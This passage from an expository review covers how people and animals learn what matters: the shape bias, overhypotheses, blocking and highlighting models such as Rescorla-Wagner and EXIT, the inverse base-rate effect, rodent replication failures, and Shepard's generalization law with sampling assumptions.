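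In the main test, participants learned by trial and error which of three keys to press for each of six pictures. A correct answer produced a "goal" figure and a wrong answer a "non-goal" figure. Each block of 72 trials used eight figures that combined two shapes, two colours and two fills. In some blocks, a single feature separated goals from non-goals. For example, every filled figure could be a goal and every unfilled one a non-goal. In other blocks, people had to consider all three features. These are the Type I and Type VI structures from Shepard, Hovland and Jenkins's experiment, applied here to the feedback instead of to the objects people were classifying.

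Of the 71 people who finished, the researchers analysed data from the 51 who met their standards for attention and understanding. These participants learned the correct keys better when one feature identified the goals (t(50) = 3.31, p = 0.002), a difference of a little under half a standard deviation. Both kinds of block had the same number of goal figures and showed them equally often, so repetition can't explain the result. Every trial began with a labelled display of the current goal and non-goal figures, so participants didn't need a rule, but they seem to have simplified the goals anyway.

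People also recognized goal figures less accurately in the harder blocks, which might have slowed their learning directly. Molinaro and Collins consider this unlikely because a person's drop in recognition didn't significantly predict their drop in learning. With 51 people, though, this test could miss a moderate relationship. In a separate experiment with 54 people, learning got worse as the number of pairs of goal and non-goal images in a block rose from one to four, which fits the idea that goals take up working memory.

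A short rule can be a proxy for the full goal. Someone who stores the rule "purple figures are goals" may misjudge a new figure if the colour was incidental. Molinaro and Collins suggest testing whether compression causes such errors, but their experiments didn't include new outcomes.

### How children come to expect shape

Some expectations that look built in may come from earlier learning. The best-studied case is the *shape bias*, children's tendency to extend a new name to objects of the same shape. *Examining the robustness and generalizability of the shape bias*, a meta-analysis of 71 studies, found a robust effect overall, but a conference version of the analysis noted that studies of English-speaking children dominate this literature.

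In *Object Name Learning Provides On-the-Job Training for Attention* (2002), Smith, Jones and colleagues tried to create the bias before it would normally appear. They taught eight 17-month-olds four invented names in weekly play sessions over seven weeks. Each name belonged to two objects with the same shape but different colours, textures and sizes. The experimenter named the objects repeatedly and showed the child an object of another shape, saying it did not have that name.

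The children then picked another object with the same name from three choices, one matching in shape, one in colour and one in texture. For the names they had learned, they chose the shape match 88% of the time, compared with 36% for eight children without training. When both the names and the objects were new, the figures were 70% and 34%, where guessing would give 33%. The trained children had therefore learned something about names in general, as well as the particular names they were taught.

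Parents of the trained children also reported that their children had learned an average of 41 new object names over about eight weeks, compared with 14 in the untrained group. The groups showed no such difference for other kinds of words.

A second experiment compared three groups of eight children. One group had the same training as before and again extended new names by shape on 65% of trials. Another group played with the same objects without hearing names for them. A third learned two names that went with colour and two that went with texture. Both of these groups learned what the training objects had in common but chose at chance when the names and the objects were both new. Smith and colleagues concluded that children had to learn names for things that shared a shape to develop the shape bias. They argued that the bias need not be innate, because learning words can train children's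 attention to the dimension that helps them learn more words.

The groups were very small, and parents supplied the vocabulary counts. In *Autistic Children Learn the Shape Bias for Object Labels*, Belluck, Nguyen and colleagues also increased shape choices through training but found no evidence of a larger vocabulary afterwards. Their sample was small too.

Comparisons between cultures also suggest that experience matters. In *The origins of the shape bias*, Jara-Ettinger, Levy and colleagues tested children in the United States and children of the Tsimane', an Indigenous people of the Bolivian Amazon who live with fewer manufactured objects. Shape is a better guide to what counts as a cup or a toothbrush than it is for many plants and stones. When shown simple solid objects, the American children applied a new name to objects of the same shape, but the Tsimane' children didn't, and adults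 differed in the same way. Tsimane' participants did avoid objects that had nothing in common with the named one, so they evidently understood the task. The two groups differ in language and customs as well as surroundings, and the study doesn't establish which of these was responsible.

Researchers also disagree about whether children learn a habit of attending to shape when they hear a name, or a belief that things of the same kind tend to share a shape. In *How Specific is the Shape Bias?*, three-year-olds favoured shape both when extending a new name and when finding an object of the same kind, which supports the second account. The results from the younger children in Smith and colleagues' no-name group support the first.

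### Learning what to expect

The philosopher Nelson Goodman described this kind of learning in 1955 with an example about marbles. Someone empties several bags and finds that each contains either only black marbles or only white ones. They draw one black marble from a new bag and conclude that the rest of the marbles in it are black. A single marble wouldn't normally justify this conclusion, but they have learned from the earlier bags that marbles in the same bag share a colour. Goodman used the term *overhypothesis* for a general belief like this, which limits the more specific hypotheses worth considering.

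Kemp, Perfors and Tenenbaum (2007), in *Learning overhypotheses with hierarchical Bayesian models*, showed how a learner could acquire one. Their model applies Bayes' rule at two levels, to the contents of each bag and to bags in general. At the general level, β is the overall share of black marbles and α measures how mixed the bags are. When α is close to 0, each bag is nearly all one colour. When α is large, every bag resembles the overall mixture. If a person has drawn n marbles from a new bag and k of them were black, then for given values of α and β:

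P(next marble is black) = (k + α × β) / (n + α)

Suppose half of all marbles are black and a person has drawn one black marble from a new bag. If α is 1, the next marble from that bag is black with probability 1.5/2, or 0.75. If α is 0.02, the probability is 1.01/1.02, or about 0.99. The learner doesn't need to know α in advance. After seeing ten all-black bags and ten all-white ones, the full model inferred that α was probably small and predicted that 99% of the marbles in the new bag would be black. A version that couldn't learn about bags in general still predicted 75%.

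The same calculation works for words, with names in place of bags and a separate α for each stimulus dimension. Smith and colleagues' training used four pairs of objects, and the two objects in each pair shared a name and a shape. If there are ten equally common shapes, two objects with the same name will match in shape 14% of the time when α for shape is 20, and 98% of the time when it is 0.02. Four matching pairs are therefore about 2,200 times as probable under the smaller value. The colours and textures never matched, which favours a larger α for those dimensions. This helps explain how a child could learn something about names in general from eight objects.

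Kemp and colleagues also use the model to calculate that, for a fixed number of objects, two objects for each of as many names as possible would work best. A learner who sees only one object per name can't tell whether objects that share a name share a shape, and one who sees 32 objects for each of two names gets to know those names well but learns little about names in general.

The model doesn't reproduce all of Smith and colleagues' results. It predicts that the children who heard no names would also acquire a general shape bias, provided they understood which objects belonged together. Kemp and colleagues suggest they may not have. Learning can explain where many expectations come from, but some must be there at the start. The model can handle a shape it has never seen, but it must be able to recognize that shape as a shape, and someone must supply its initial beliefs about α.

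### Where the two views part

The two views have much in common. An overhypothesis that names follow shape has much the same effect as a high attention weight on shape in the generalized context model, since both make colour differences matter less. Either can explain why people carry a preference from one task to the next. Smith and colleagues describe their results as learned attention, while Kemp and colleagues describe the same results as a learned overhypothesis. The shape bias therefore isn't evidence for one view over the other.

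The two views differ more clearly in their predictions for arbitrary stimuli, such as meaningless symbols, about which people have no expectations. If people learn quickly only because they already know what tends to matter, they should learn slowly with such stimuli and show no strong preference for any dimension. If people learn what to attend to from feedback, they should still come to favour the useful dimension during the task.

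In Dubey and colleagues' fully disguised game, how things looked was no guide to how they behaved, so players had no useful visual dimension to learn from feedback. Neither view would predict fast learning there, so the game doesn't support the first prediction over its rival. When the textures were unfamiliar but consistent, players did learn what they meant. Rehder and Hoffman's students also learned to look only at the relevant symbol, though they could not tell in advance from the symbols which one it was. People can therefore learn what matters without specific expectations about the materials.

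This evidence does not rule out a more general version of the expectations view. People may start with only the assumptions that rules are simple and that similar things behave alike, and learn the rest as they go. A hierarchical Bayesian learner can discover during a task that one arbitrary dimension is useful. To distinguish this version from learned attention, an experiment needs arbitrary cues that predict the outcome equally well.

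A Bayesian learner with no initial preference between two such cues would stay undecided no matter how many examples it saw. Yet most of Matsuka and Corter's students came to rely mainly on one of two equally good dimensions, perhaps because looking up both took effort. Changing the order of the examples provides another test. A learner who applies Bayes' theorem to a fixed set of rules, treating each example as independent evidence, ends up with the same odds whatever the order. But order can matter a great deal for a learner whose attention shifts in response to errors, because what it attends to early affects what it learns later.

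## What blocking and highlighting show

Two experimental designs, blocking and highlighting, show how the order of examples affects what people learn. Both involve *cue competition*, in which learning about one cue reduces learning about another that appears with it. Psychologists explain this in three main ways. People may learn only when an outcome surprises them, so they learn little about a cue added after they can already predict the outcome. They may learn to shift attention away from such a cue. Or they may reason explicitly that they don't need it.

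### Learning from surprise

Leon Kamin reported blocking in 1969. He gave one group of rats a noise followed by a foot shock until they had learned to fear the noise. He then presented a light together with the noise before the shock. A control group had only this second stage. When Kamin later tested the light alone, the control rats showed strong fear and the first group showed little. Both groups had experienced the light with the shock equally often, as Maes, Boddez and colleagues point out in *The elusive nature of the blocking effect* (2016), so pairing a cue with an outcome can't be enough to produce learning. Kamin suggested that learning requires surprise, and that the first group learned little about the light because they already expected the shock.

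*Blocking* is this weak learning about a new cue because a cue shown with it already predicts the outcome. In 1972 Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner expressed the idea as a formula, which Fixman, Abati and colleagues (2026) include in *PALMS*, a program for simulating theories of learning. For a cue B that is present on a trial:

change in V_B = α_B × β × (λ − ΣV)

V_B is the strength of the association between B and the outcome. λ is 1 if the outcome occurs and 0 if it doesn't, and ΣV is the total strength of all the cues present, so the bracketed term is the prediction error. The constants α_B and β are the salience of the cue and of the outcome, and their product is the learning rate. Blocking follows because all the cues on a trial share one prediction error.

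Suppose the learning rate is 0.5 for every cue. Three trials with A alone raise its strength to 0.5, then 0.75, then 0.875. When A and B then appear together, the error is only 0.125, so B gains 0.0625. For a control learner with no earlier training, the error on the first joint trial is 1, so B gains 0.5. The blocking index is one minus the ratio of the first gain to the second, which is 0.875 here. An index of 0 means no blocking, and 1 means B gained nothing. More joint trials don't increase B's strength, because A and B together predict the outcome perfectly after the first one.

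A and B are confounded in the second stage. A learner new to both cues gives them equal credit, while a learner who already knew one of them gives that cue nearly all the credit. The same formula trains a simple one-layer neural network, so the network shows blocking too.

### A tie that people break

Experiments on people usually replace lights and shocks with words on a screen and keys to press. Kruschke sets out the two designs side by side. A full stop joins cues that appear together, and an arrow points to the correct response.

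| Stage | Blocking | Highlighting |
|---|---|---|
| Early training | A → X; F → Y | I.PE → E |
| Late training | A.B → X; C.D → Y | I.PE → E; I.PL → L |
| Test, with usual answer | B.D: Y; A.C: X | I: E; PE.PL: L |

In the blocking design, C and D are a control pair that first appears in the late stage. When B and D appear together and predict different responses, people mostly choose the response that D predicts, because they have learned less about B.

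In the highlighting design, people learn outcome E early and outcome L late. The cue PE perfectly predicts E, and PL perfectly predicts L. A third cue, I, is an imperfect predictor because it occurs with both outcomes. Over the whole experiment people see I.PE and I.PL equally often, so the two outcomes differ only in when they are learned. Yet people strongly prefer E when they see I alone and strongly prefer L when they see PE and PL together, a pattern called *highlighting*. A general preference for the earlier outcome can't explain this because it would predict E on both tests, and a general preference for the later outcome would predict L on both.

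Rescorla and Wagner's rule can't produce this pattern if training continues until the errors disappear. Consider the three cues' strengths for outcome E, all starting at zero. I must end up with a strength that adds to PE's to make 1, and to PL's to make 0. I is also present on every trial, always with one of the other two, and both cues on a trial change by the same amount. The strength of I therefore always equals the strengths of PE and PL added together. Only one set of numbers meets all three conditions: 1/3 for I, 2/3 for PE and −1/3 for PL. For outcome L, the strengths of PE and PL are the other way round and I again has 1/3. So I supports both outcomes equally, and so does PE.PL, with 2/3 − 1/3 = 1/3 for each. The order of training leaves no trace. (If the late stage mixes the two cases equally and the learning steps are small, the model leans towards E for PE.PL until it reaches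 the tie, and so never gives the human answer.)

### How EXIT produces highlighting

Kruschke's model *EXIT* adds attention to this kind of learning. It treats cues as present or absent, and the attention a cue receives multiplies its influence on both the model's response and its learning. Like RASHNL, EXIT moves attention away from misleading cues before it updates its associations. It stores the shift for use with similar combinations of cues, whereas ALCOVE and RASHNL apply the same learned attention to every example.

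By the time I.PL first appears, I already predicts E. Attending to I therefore produces a wrong prediction, so EXIT shifts attention to PL. Because the model then hardly attends to I while learning that the answer is L, the association between I and E survives, and PL forms a strong association with L instead of splitting the learning with I. With I.PE there is no error to correct, so attention stays divided between the two cues.

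In a simplified example, suppose the attention given to the two cues on a trial adds up to 1 and the learning rate is 0.5. Early training has divided attention equally between I and PE and given each an association of 1 with E. On the first I.PL trial, I makes the model predict E with a strength of 0.5. If attention stays equal, the association between I and E falls by 0.125. If attention shifts to 0.1 on I and 0.9 on PL before the model updates the association, the mistaken prediction shrinks to 0.1 and the association falls by only 0.005.

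Suppose training then continues until the errors disappear, with attention fixed at 0.5 and 0.5 for I.PE and at 0.1 and 0.9 for I.PL. Cue I alone now supports E with a strength of 0.99 and L with 0.06. With equal attention to the two cues, PE.PL supports L with 0.52 and E with 0.45. If attention also favours PL at the test, by 0.6 to 0.4, the strengths become 0.64 for L and 0.34 for E. With equal attention throughout training, the tie would return. The shift of attention therefore breaks the symmetry, and the order of training matters because it determines which cue causes the error.

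EXIT handles blocking in a similar way. Once A predicts X, B is only a distraction, and the model learns to ignore it. If B is salient, meaning that it attracts a lot of attention to begin with, ignoring it should be difficult, and B might even take some control over responding away from A. Kruschke reports that experiments on people and animals have confirmed this prediction. Rescorla and Wagner's rule lets a salient B gain more of the remaining strength, but A shouldn't lose any unless the two cues together predict too much.

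### Bayesian learners that pass messages

People also show blocking when the stages come in the opposite order. They first learn that A and B together lead to X, then see A alone lead to X, and then judge B less likely to lead to X. Rescorla and Wagner's rule can't explain this *backward blocking* because it changes the strength only of cues that are present, and EXIT can't explain it either.

A Bayesian learner easily produces backward blocking. Suppose it starts with three equally probable hypotheses, that only A leads to X, only B does, or either one does. A trial in which A and B together lead to X fits all three, so the probability that B leads to X is 2/3. A trial in which A alone leads to X then rules out the second hypothesis, and the probability for B falls to 1/2 without B appearing again. The result would be the same if the trial with A alone had come first, so such a learner cannot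 reproduce highlighting, which depends on the order of trials.

Kruschke's *locally Bayesian learning* is an attempt to get both. It divides the learner into two layers, each with many hypotheses that it updates by Bayes' rule. One layer learns which cues to attend to, and the other learns which outcome follows from the attended cues. After feedback, the outcome layer finds the allocation of attention that best fits the correct answer, given its current beliefs. That allocation becomes the target for the attention layer, and then both layers learn.

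In the highlighting design, the outcome layer already believes that I leads to E when I.PL is paired with L. The attention allocation that best fits its beliefs ignores I, so the attention layer learns to ignore I when PL is present. The outcome layer then treats the trial as evidence about PL alone and keeps its belief about I. Each layer updates correctly on its input, but the outcome layer has filtered out the evidence against its belief. The order of training matters because the allocation that the attention layer learns depends on the outcome layer's beliefs at the time.

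Kruschke also gives a practical argument for the division: a learner with two small sets of hypotheses has far less to keep track of than one that considers every combination. Direct evidence for the division is more limited. One study found suggestive signs of backward blocking for cues that indicated which other cues were relevant, which the model predicts if its attention layer is also Bayesian.

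### Later learning, gaze and age

The explanations based on surprise and on attention make different predictions about how quickly people will later learn about a blocked cue. In Rescorla and Wagner's rule, a cue's learning rate depends on its physical salience and never changes, so a blocked cue that now predicts something new should become associated with it as fast as any other cue. Kruschke and others have found in several experiments that people learn more slowly about a blocked cue, which suggests that they have learned to ignore it.

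An experiment that added a new task after highlighting gives stronger evidence, because everyone had to learn about the same cue. In the new task, the I cues predicted two new outcomes. People learned this more easily when I appeared with PE than when it appeared with PL. EXIT predicts this difference because people should have learned to ignore I when PL is present but not when PE is.

Theories of learned attention disagree about which cues attract attention. As Fixman and colleagues explain, Nicholas Mackintosh proposed in 1975 that attention goes to the best available predictors, while John Pearce and Geoffrey Hall proposed in 1980 that it goes to cues whose consequences are still uncertain. Either idea can explain why the blocked cue, B, loses attention, Mackintosh's because B is redundant and Pearce and Hall's because the outcome that follows B is no surprise. Le Pelley and colleagues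 found a great deal of evidence in people for Mackintosh's principle and relatively little for Pearce and Hall's. EXIT belongs to Mackintosh's tradition.

People who show more blocking also tend to show more highlighting. In eye-tracking studies, both effects tended to be larger in people who looked more unequally at the competing cues during the test, which also supports the link to attention.

Reasoning could still explain these effects. Someone who concludes that B is useless may deliberately ignore it, look at it less and be slow to learn about it later. If the effects depend on deliberate reasoning, they should be weaker in people who have more trouble holding and manipulating information in mind. Mutter, Holder and colleagues tested this in *Aging and the Role of Attention in Associative Learning* (2018) by comparing students with adults whose average age was about 70.

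In the first experiment, which used the blocking design, 24 people in each age group learned which key to press for words such as "ocean" and "tiger". The older adults were less accurate early on (81% correct against 89%), but both groups showed clear blocking, with no significant difference between them. The second experiment used the highlighting design with 23 people in each age group, and both groups showed the effect. Working memory scores correlated with accuracy during training (0.35 to 0.50) but not with the size of either effect (−0.10 for blocking and −0.01 for highlighting). Scores on a test of the ability to discover and change rules showed the same pattern.

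The third experiment looked at attention more directly. People learned to categorize pairs of squares, one green and one filled with lines, where only one feature, either the shade of green or the thickness of the lines, predicted the category. In between, they had to report the position of a small white dot as fast as possible, with the squares only as background. Both young and older adults responded faster when the dot appeared on the kind of square that had been predictive. In an earlier version with young adults, this advantage appeared when the dot came a quarter of a second after the squares, but not a full second after. An automatic pull on attention would fade like that, whereas a deliberate strategy should have had more effect with more time.

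These findings make it unlikely that blocking and highlighting depend mainly on effortful reasoning. They are weaker evidence that the two age groups are equal. In the blocking experiment, the Bayesian comparison for the crucial B.D trials favoured equality by a factor of only about 1.3, and Mutter and colleagues calculated that detecting even the largest age difference in their data would take more than 250 people.

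### The rare disease

The case for reasoning rests mostly on the *inverse base-rate effect*, which is closely related to highlighting. Wills illustrates it with invented diseases in the talk *The Inverse Base-Rate Effect*. Patients with a sore throat and a rash have Jominy fever. Patients with a sore throat and nausea have Phipps syndrome, which is a third as common. For a patient with a rash and nausea, about 65% of answers are Phipps syndrome, even though each symptom has perfectly predicted its own disease and Jominy fever is more common. For a sore throat alone, about 70% of answers are Jominy fever, so people haven't simply missed which disease is more common, and they don't choose the rare one whenever they are in doubt.

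Kruschke explains this effect the same way he explains highlighting. People learn the common disease first because they see it more often. When they then see a patient with a sore throat and nausea who has the rare disease, they wrongly predict the common one, and this error shifts their attention from the sore throat to the nausea.

In 2001, Juslin, Wennerholm and Winman proposed that people choose the rare disease by reasoning. On their account, people know the common disease well, notice that a rash with nausea doesn't match it, and eliminate it, which leaves the rare disease as a guess. This explanation doesn't require attention to shift during learning.

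Elimination should produce the error whether or not the diseases share a symptom, such as the sore throat, but EXIT produces it only when they do. In an experiment by Wills and colleagues in 2014, people chose the rare disease for the conflicting pair 64% of the time when the diseases had shared a symptom, and only 5% when they hadn't. A later brain-imaging experiment found a smaller difference, 65% versus 56%, so the shared symptom may not always matter so much.

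Another result of the 2014 experiment is hard to explain with any theory in which people add up associations. When people saw each distinctive symptom alone, they gave the right answer 88% of the time for the common disease and 67% of the time for the rare one. Yet when the two symptoms appeared together, they chose the rare disease more often. Recordings of brain activity suggested that the rare disease's symptom also attracted more attention, but only if the diseases had shared a symptom. EXIT can explain the result because extra attention to the rare disease's symptom can outweigh its weaker association.

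Some evidence favours reasoning. Winman and colleagues found that adults showed the effect while children answered at chance. Among the adults, only those who worked out an abstract rule in a separate task showed it. But another research group has found highlighting in young children, and people who work out rules also tend to learn faster, which could help them with the rare disease. Lamberts and Kent obtained the effect when people had only 300 milliseconds to respond, which leaves little time to reason by elimination during the test, though people could have reasoned during training.

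People's own accounts of their choices don't help much in explaining them. In one experiment, 19 of 30 people clearly favoured the rare disease, but 15 of those 19 said immediately afterwards that they had chosen the common one. Only one person described anything like elimination.

Giving people a second task is a more direct test of whether the effect takes effort. When Dome and Wills had people remember digits during both training and test, choices of the rare disease fell from 65% to 50%. Wills takes this as evidence for EXIT, assuming that shifting attention takes effort. But reasoning takes effort too, so the result doesn't distinguish between the two accounts. It is also hard to reconcile with Mutter and colleagues' finding of no connection between highlighting and working memory. Perhaps shifting attention needs some spare capacity, which nearly everyone has until a second task uses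 it up.

### Does it take an error?

In EXIT, correcting a wrong prediction shifts attention. Dome and Wills (2026) removed this correction in *Errorless Irrationality*. They showed people sentences that gave each patient's symptoms and disease together, so they had nothing to predict and received no feedback. Three in four patients had the common disease. At the test, the 125 people whose data were analysed chose the rare disease for the conflicting symptoms 67% of the time and the common disease for the shared symptom 68% of the time.

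People might still have made silent predictions while reading, since they know that diseases cause symptoms. In a second experiment, Dome and Wills used arrangements of three black shapes, in changing positions, and asked people only to memorize them. Two of the shapes stood in for the diseases, but nothing distinguished them from the other shapes. When people later had to complete a partial arrangement, the 86 included in the analysis chose the rare shape for the conflicting pair 73% of the time. About half the participants didn't remember the original arrangements well enough to be included, so this figure describes only people who learned them well.

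EXIT can't be applied to these experiments as it stands because it needs someone to supply the right answer. Dome and Wills' own model, *OSCAR*, generates its error internally by reconstructing the whole arrangement from its parts, and errors in the reconstruction drive both learning and attention. The experiments are evidence that people don't need a teacher, but they leave open whether people learn by correcting their own predictions.

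OSCAR explains the rare choice differently from EXIT. The shared symptom becomes a strong sign of the common disease, so the model has to learn that nausea rules that disease out. It learns less strongly that a rash rules out the rare one. When rash and nausea appear together, they therefore suppress the common disease more than the rare one. This effect comes from learned associations and not from an inference at the test, though it looks a little like elimination.

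Using eye tracking, Don, Beesley and Livesey found that during training people looked longer at the rare disease's symptom than at the shared one, as EXIT predicts. At the test, people looked about equally at the two conflicting symptoms, although EXIT predicts that the rare one should keep its advantage. OSCAR reproduces both findings, but only with extra assumptions that convert its attention into looking times. On a large dataset from the ordinary task with feedback, another network with rapid shifts of attention fitted best overall, and EXIT fitted slightly more than half of the individuals better than OSCAR did.

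OSCAR gives each cue a separate attention value for every outcome. In *Why shared attention vectors fail*, Dome (2026) argues that models with one value per cue need this change. These models add up the errors from all outcomes, so if a cue is informative about one outcome but useless for several others, the errors from the others outweigh the error from that one, and attention to the cue drops to zero. In simulations with four cues and three outcomes, all the single values fell to zero, whatever the size of the learning steps. With separate values, 8 of the 12 stayed above zero. However, Dome trained the associations before letting attention change. EXIT learns both together and has fitted people's choices in many experiments, so the problem may be less serious in those experiments than in the simulations.

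### Failures to find blocking in rodents

Maes and colleagues reported 15 experiments on mice and rats, none of which produced a significant blocking effect, although textbooks treat blocking as one of the most solid findings in the study of learning. They had set out to establish a dependable procedure for studying it in rodents. The experiments took place in three laboratories and used both shocks and food. They included every blocking study in animals that the senior researcher had run or supervised since 2004, apart from two early failures with missing records, so selective reporting doesn't explain the results. The combined data were almost eight times as probable if there was no blocking as if there was.

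For their last experiment, Maes and colleagues registered their plan in advance and repeated a published study that had found blocking. They used 60 rats, enough to give them a better than 90% chance of detecting an effect as large as the original, but found no sign of blocking. However, the control rats hardly responded to the new cue either, so the blocked rats could not have responded much less. Leaving out the experiments with this problem barely changed the overall result.

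Maes and colleagues concluded that blocking depends heavily on details of procedure that nobody fully understands, and that journals may have made it look more dependable by publishing mostly successes. Other evidence fits this conclusion. *Critical evidence for the prediction error theory in associative learning* reports clear blocking in crickets, which learned less about an odour if a visual pattern already signalled the reward. But *The effect of the amount of blocking cue training on blocking* notes that there are few demonstrations in mice. Schmidt and De Houwer (2019) note that a related form of cue competition weakens when training is long or when the cues predict the outcome poorly. *Equidistant Landmarks Fail to Produce the Blocking Effect in Spatial Learning* (2025) reports no blocking in healthy adults who learned to find their way in a virtual pool.

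Critics have replied that the rodent experiments weren't fair tests. Seraganian (2022), in *Strawman argument characterises critique of Kamin blocking effect*, objects to the salience of the cues, the repeated test trials and the reliance on one kind of control group. Soto had earlier argued that modern theories predict little or no blocking when both cues belong to the same sense, such as two sounds. Maes and colleagues replied in *Failures to replicate blocking are surprising and informative* that this objection applies to 10 of the 15 experiments. It doesn't apply to the preregistered one, which combined a sound with a light, but that is also the one in which the control rats hardly responded.

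Similarity between cues can hide blocking in another way. The control rats in these experiments were also trained in the first stage, but with a different cue from the one that later accompanied the new cue. If the two early cues are alike, the control rats will partly expect the outcome when the second stage begins. In the worked example, a control learner that carries over half of the 0.875 would have an error of about 0.56 on the first joint trial, and the new cue would gain 0.28 instead of 0.5. The amount of blocking measured therefore depends partly on how far learning about one cue spreads to similar cues.

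## How far people generalize along each dimension

Psychologists measure how far learning spreads with a *generalization gradient*, a curve showing how a learned response weakens as new stimuli differ more from the trained one. In a typical experiment, people or animals learn to respond to one stimulus, such as a tone of a certain pitch, and are then tested without feedback on others that differ from it by varying amounts. A steep curve means the dimension matters to the learner, and a flat one means the learner ignores it. Researchers can therefore use gradients to infer which rule a learner has picked when several fit the examples.

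In 1960 Herbert Jenkins and Robert Harrison showed how much the curve depends on training. They gave pigeons food for pecking at a key while a 1,000-hertz tone sounded. For one group the tone never stopped, so it gave no information about when pecking would bring food. These birds later pecked about equally at every pitch. Another group heard the same tone but also had periods of silence, when pecking brought no food. Their curve peaked sharply near 1,000 hertz, although they had heard no other pitch in training. In the generalized context model, a higher attention weight on a dimension also makes the curve steeper.

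Training with two similar stimuli can also move the top of the curve. In a 1959 experiment, Hanson rewarded pigeons for pecking at a 550-nanometre light. Some of the birds also saw a light of slightly longer wavelength that never brought food. Those birds later pecked most at about 540 nanometres, a colour they had never seen in training and one further from the unrewarded light. Psychologists call this *peak shift*, and people show it too.

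The usual explanation is that responding depends on the difference between two gradients. Suppose the tendency to peck is exp(−(x/20)²), where x is the distance in nanometres from a rewarded light at 550 nm, and the tendency to hold back is 0.8 times the same curve centred on an unrewarded light at 560 nm. The difference is 0.38 at 550 nm but 0.48 at 540 nm, because the tendency to hold back falls more between those two points than the tendency to peck does. This explanation needs curves with rounded tops, which are common when stimuli are easy to confuse. If both curves had a sharp, exponential peak, the difference would still be greatest at 550 nm.

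### Shepard's law

Gradients look irregular when researchers plot them against physical units, because equal steps in wavelength don't look equally large. Roger Shepard used a technique called multidimensional scaling, which places stimuli in a "psychological space" according to how similarly people or animals treat them. In 1987 he reported that gradients from many experiments had roughly the same shape when plotted against distance in this space:

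generalization = exp(−distance / μ)

The constant μ sets how far generalization reaches. Every step of the same length reduces the response by the same proportion, so if one step halves it, two steps leave a quarter.

Shepard argued that learners generalize even between stimuli they can easily tell apart, because they are uncertain how far a consequence extends. Suppose a bird eats a berry and finds it good. Good berries cover some range of darkness, which Shepard called a *consequential region*, but the bird doesn't know where the range starts or ends. If the range has length s and is equally likely to lie anywhere that includes the first berry, the probability that it also includes a berry whose darkness differs from the first by d is 1 − d/s, or 0 if d is greater than s.

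The bird doesn't know s either, so it has to average over the possible lengths. If lengths of 1, 2 and 4 are equally probable, the chance that another berry is good is 0.42 at a distance of 1, 0.17 at 2 and 0.08 at 3. The curve falls steeply at first and then levels off, because only the longest range reaches the more distant berries. One assumption about length gives Shepard's law exactly. If the probability density of s, once the bird has eaten the first berry, is s × exp(−s/μ) / μ², then:

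∫ (1 − d/s) × s × exp(−s/μ) / μ² ds = exp(−d/μ)

where the integral runs from d to infinity. Shepard found that other assumptions about length changed the shape surprisingly little, provided that no location was more likely than another.

### How a constant colour comes to look relevant

Shepard's argument covers a single example. In 2001 Joshua Tenenbaum and Thomas Griffiths extended it to several examples and to categories that aren't ranges. If a computer accepts 60 as an instance of some mathematical concept, 50 is a better guess than 51, although 51 is closer to 60. The learner still averages over hypotheses, but these are now sets such as the even numbers or the multiples of ten, so the generalization curve is jagged.

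As with the toy box, the size principle applies only if the examples were chosen in the right way, and Tenenbaum and Griffiths distinguish two cases. Under *strong sampling*, the examples are random draws from the category itself. Under *weak sampling*, they turn up for some unrelated reason, and the learner then finds out whether they belong. For a rule that covers |h| equally common cases and fits all n examples, strong sampling gives:

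probability of the examples = 1 / |h|ⁿ

This is the general form of the size principle. Under weak sampling, the odds between rules that fit don't move.

Suppose triangles come in five equally common colours. "Red triangle" covers a fifth as many cases as "triangle", so each red triangle drawn at random from the zibs favours the narrower rule by 5 to 1, and three favour it by 5³, or 125 to 1. A learner who started with even odds between these two rules would now give a blue triangle less than a 1% chance of being a zib. If "zib" means any triangle, and all three were red only because the toymaker had no other paint that day, the learner has made a spurious cue, colour, part of the rule, and seeing more red triangles would make the mistake worse.

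The size principle therefore does not solve the problem of confounded examples. In CoinRun, the coin was always next to a wall. A learner that assumed those coins were a random sample of all the coins worth getting would conclude that only coins next to walls count.

A strong prior can outweigh the size principle for the first few examples. Someone who initially thought "triangle" 1,000 times as probable as "red triangle" would still favour "triangle" by 8 to 1 after three examples, but would favour "red triangle" after five. People must have some priors of this kind. After hearing that 60, 80, 10 and 30 fit a concept, hardly anyone suspects "multiples of ten except 20 and 70", although for numbers up to 100 the size principle favours it over "multiples of ten" by about 2.4 to 1.

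Varied examples work better. A single blue triangle called "zib" rules out "red triangle". The learner could switch to "red or blue triangle", but three examples favour that rule over "triangle" by only about 16 to 1. If the three examples have three different colours, a rule limited to those colours is favoured over "triangle" by less than 5 to 1, and such a contrived rule probably also has a low prior.

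The remaining way to avoid this conclusion is to doubt that the examples are random draws from the category. Jenkins and Harrison's uninterrupted tone is a natural case of weak sampling. The tone sounded whether or not a peck earned food, so its presence at every rewarded peck was no evidence that it mattered.

The same arithmetic applies to continuous dimensions. Suppose a doctor finds hormone levels of 30, 50 and 60 in three healthy patients. If the healthy range were 30 to 70, these examples would be (30/40)³, or 0.42, times as probable as if it were 30 to 60. For levels of 58, 59 and 60, the same 10-unit extension gives a ratio of 0.005. For ten patients spread between 30 and 60, it gives 0.06. Generalization should therefore fall off more steeply beyond the examples as they accumulate or cluster more tightly. When examples vary widely on one dimension and little on another, people should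 generalize further along the one that varies widely. Tenenbaum found this pattern when he asked people to estimate healthy levels of two biochemical compounds.

Models based on remembered examples, or *exemplars*, don't naturally predict this narrowing. In the generalized context model, each additional example of a category adds to an object's total similarity to that category, so more examples within the same range make a new object a more likely member. Hendrickson, Perfors and colleagues (2019), in *Sample size, number of categories and sampling assumptions*, point out that the leading models of categorization and generalization make qualitatively different predictions, though the two problems are closely related.

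### What people assume about the examples

In *Sampling Assumptions in Inductive Generalization*, Navarro, Dry and Lee tested whether people's gradients narrow as they see more examples. They told 22 students, for example, the temperatures at which a bacterium was known to survive, and asked how likely it was to survive at 24 others. They then added more examples and asked again. Several times, the new examples left one end of the known range unchanged, so a learner who assumed weak sampling had no reason to change any estimate beyond that end. The students did lower their estimates there, but by an average of only 2.3 percentage points.

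The average hides large differences between people. Navarro and colleagues fitted each person's answers with a model that mixes the two assumptions:

probability of an example = (1 − θ) / N + θ / |h|

N is the number of possible items, and θ is the share of examples that the person treats as random draws from the category. At θ = 0 the person assumes weak sampling, and at θ = 1 strong sampling. The best-fitting θ was 0 for some people and 1 for others, but most values were low in two of the three scenarios. Navarro and colleagues compare these low values to conservatism, the tendency to revise beliefs more slowly than Bayes' rule recommends. They think low values may be sensible, because real examples are often near-copies of one another and carry less information than the same number of independent examples would.

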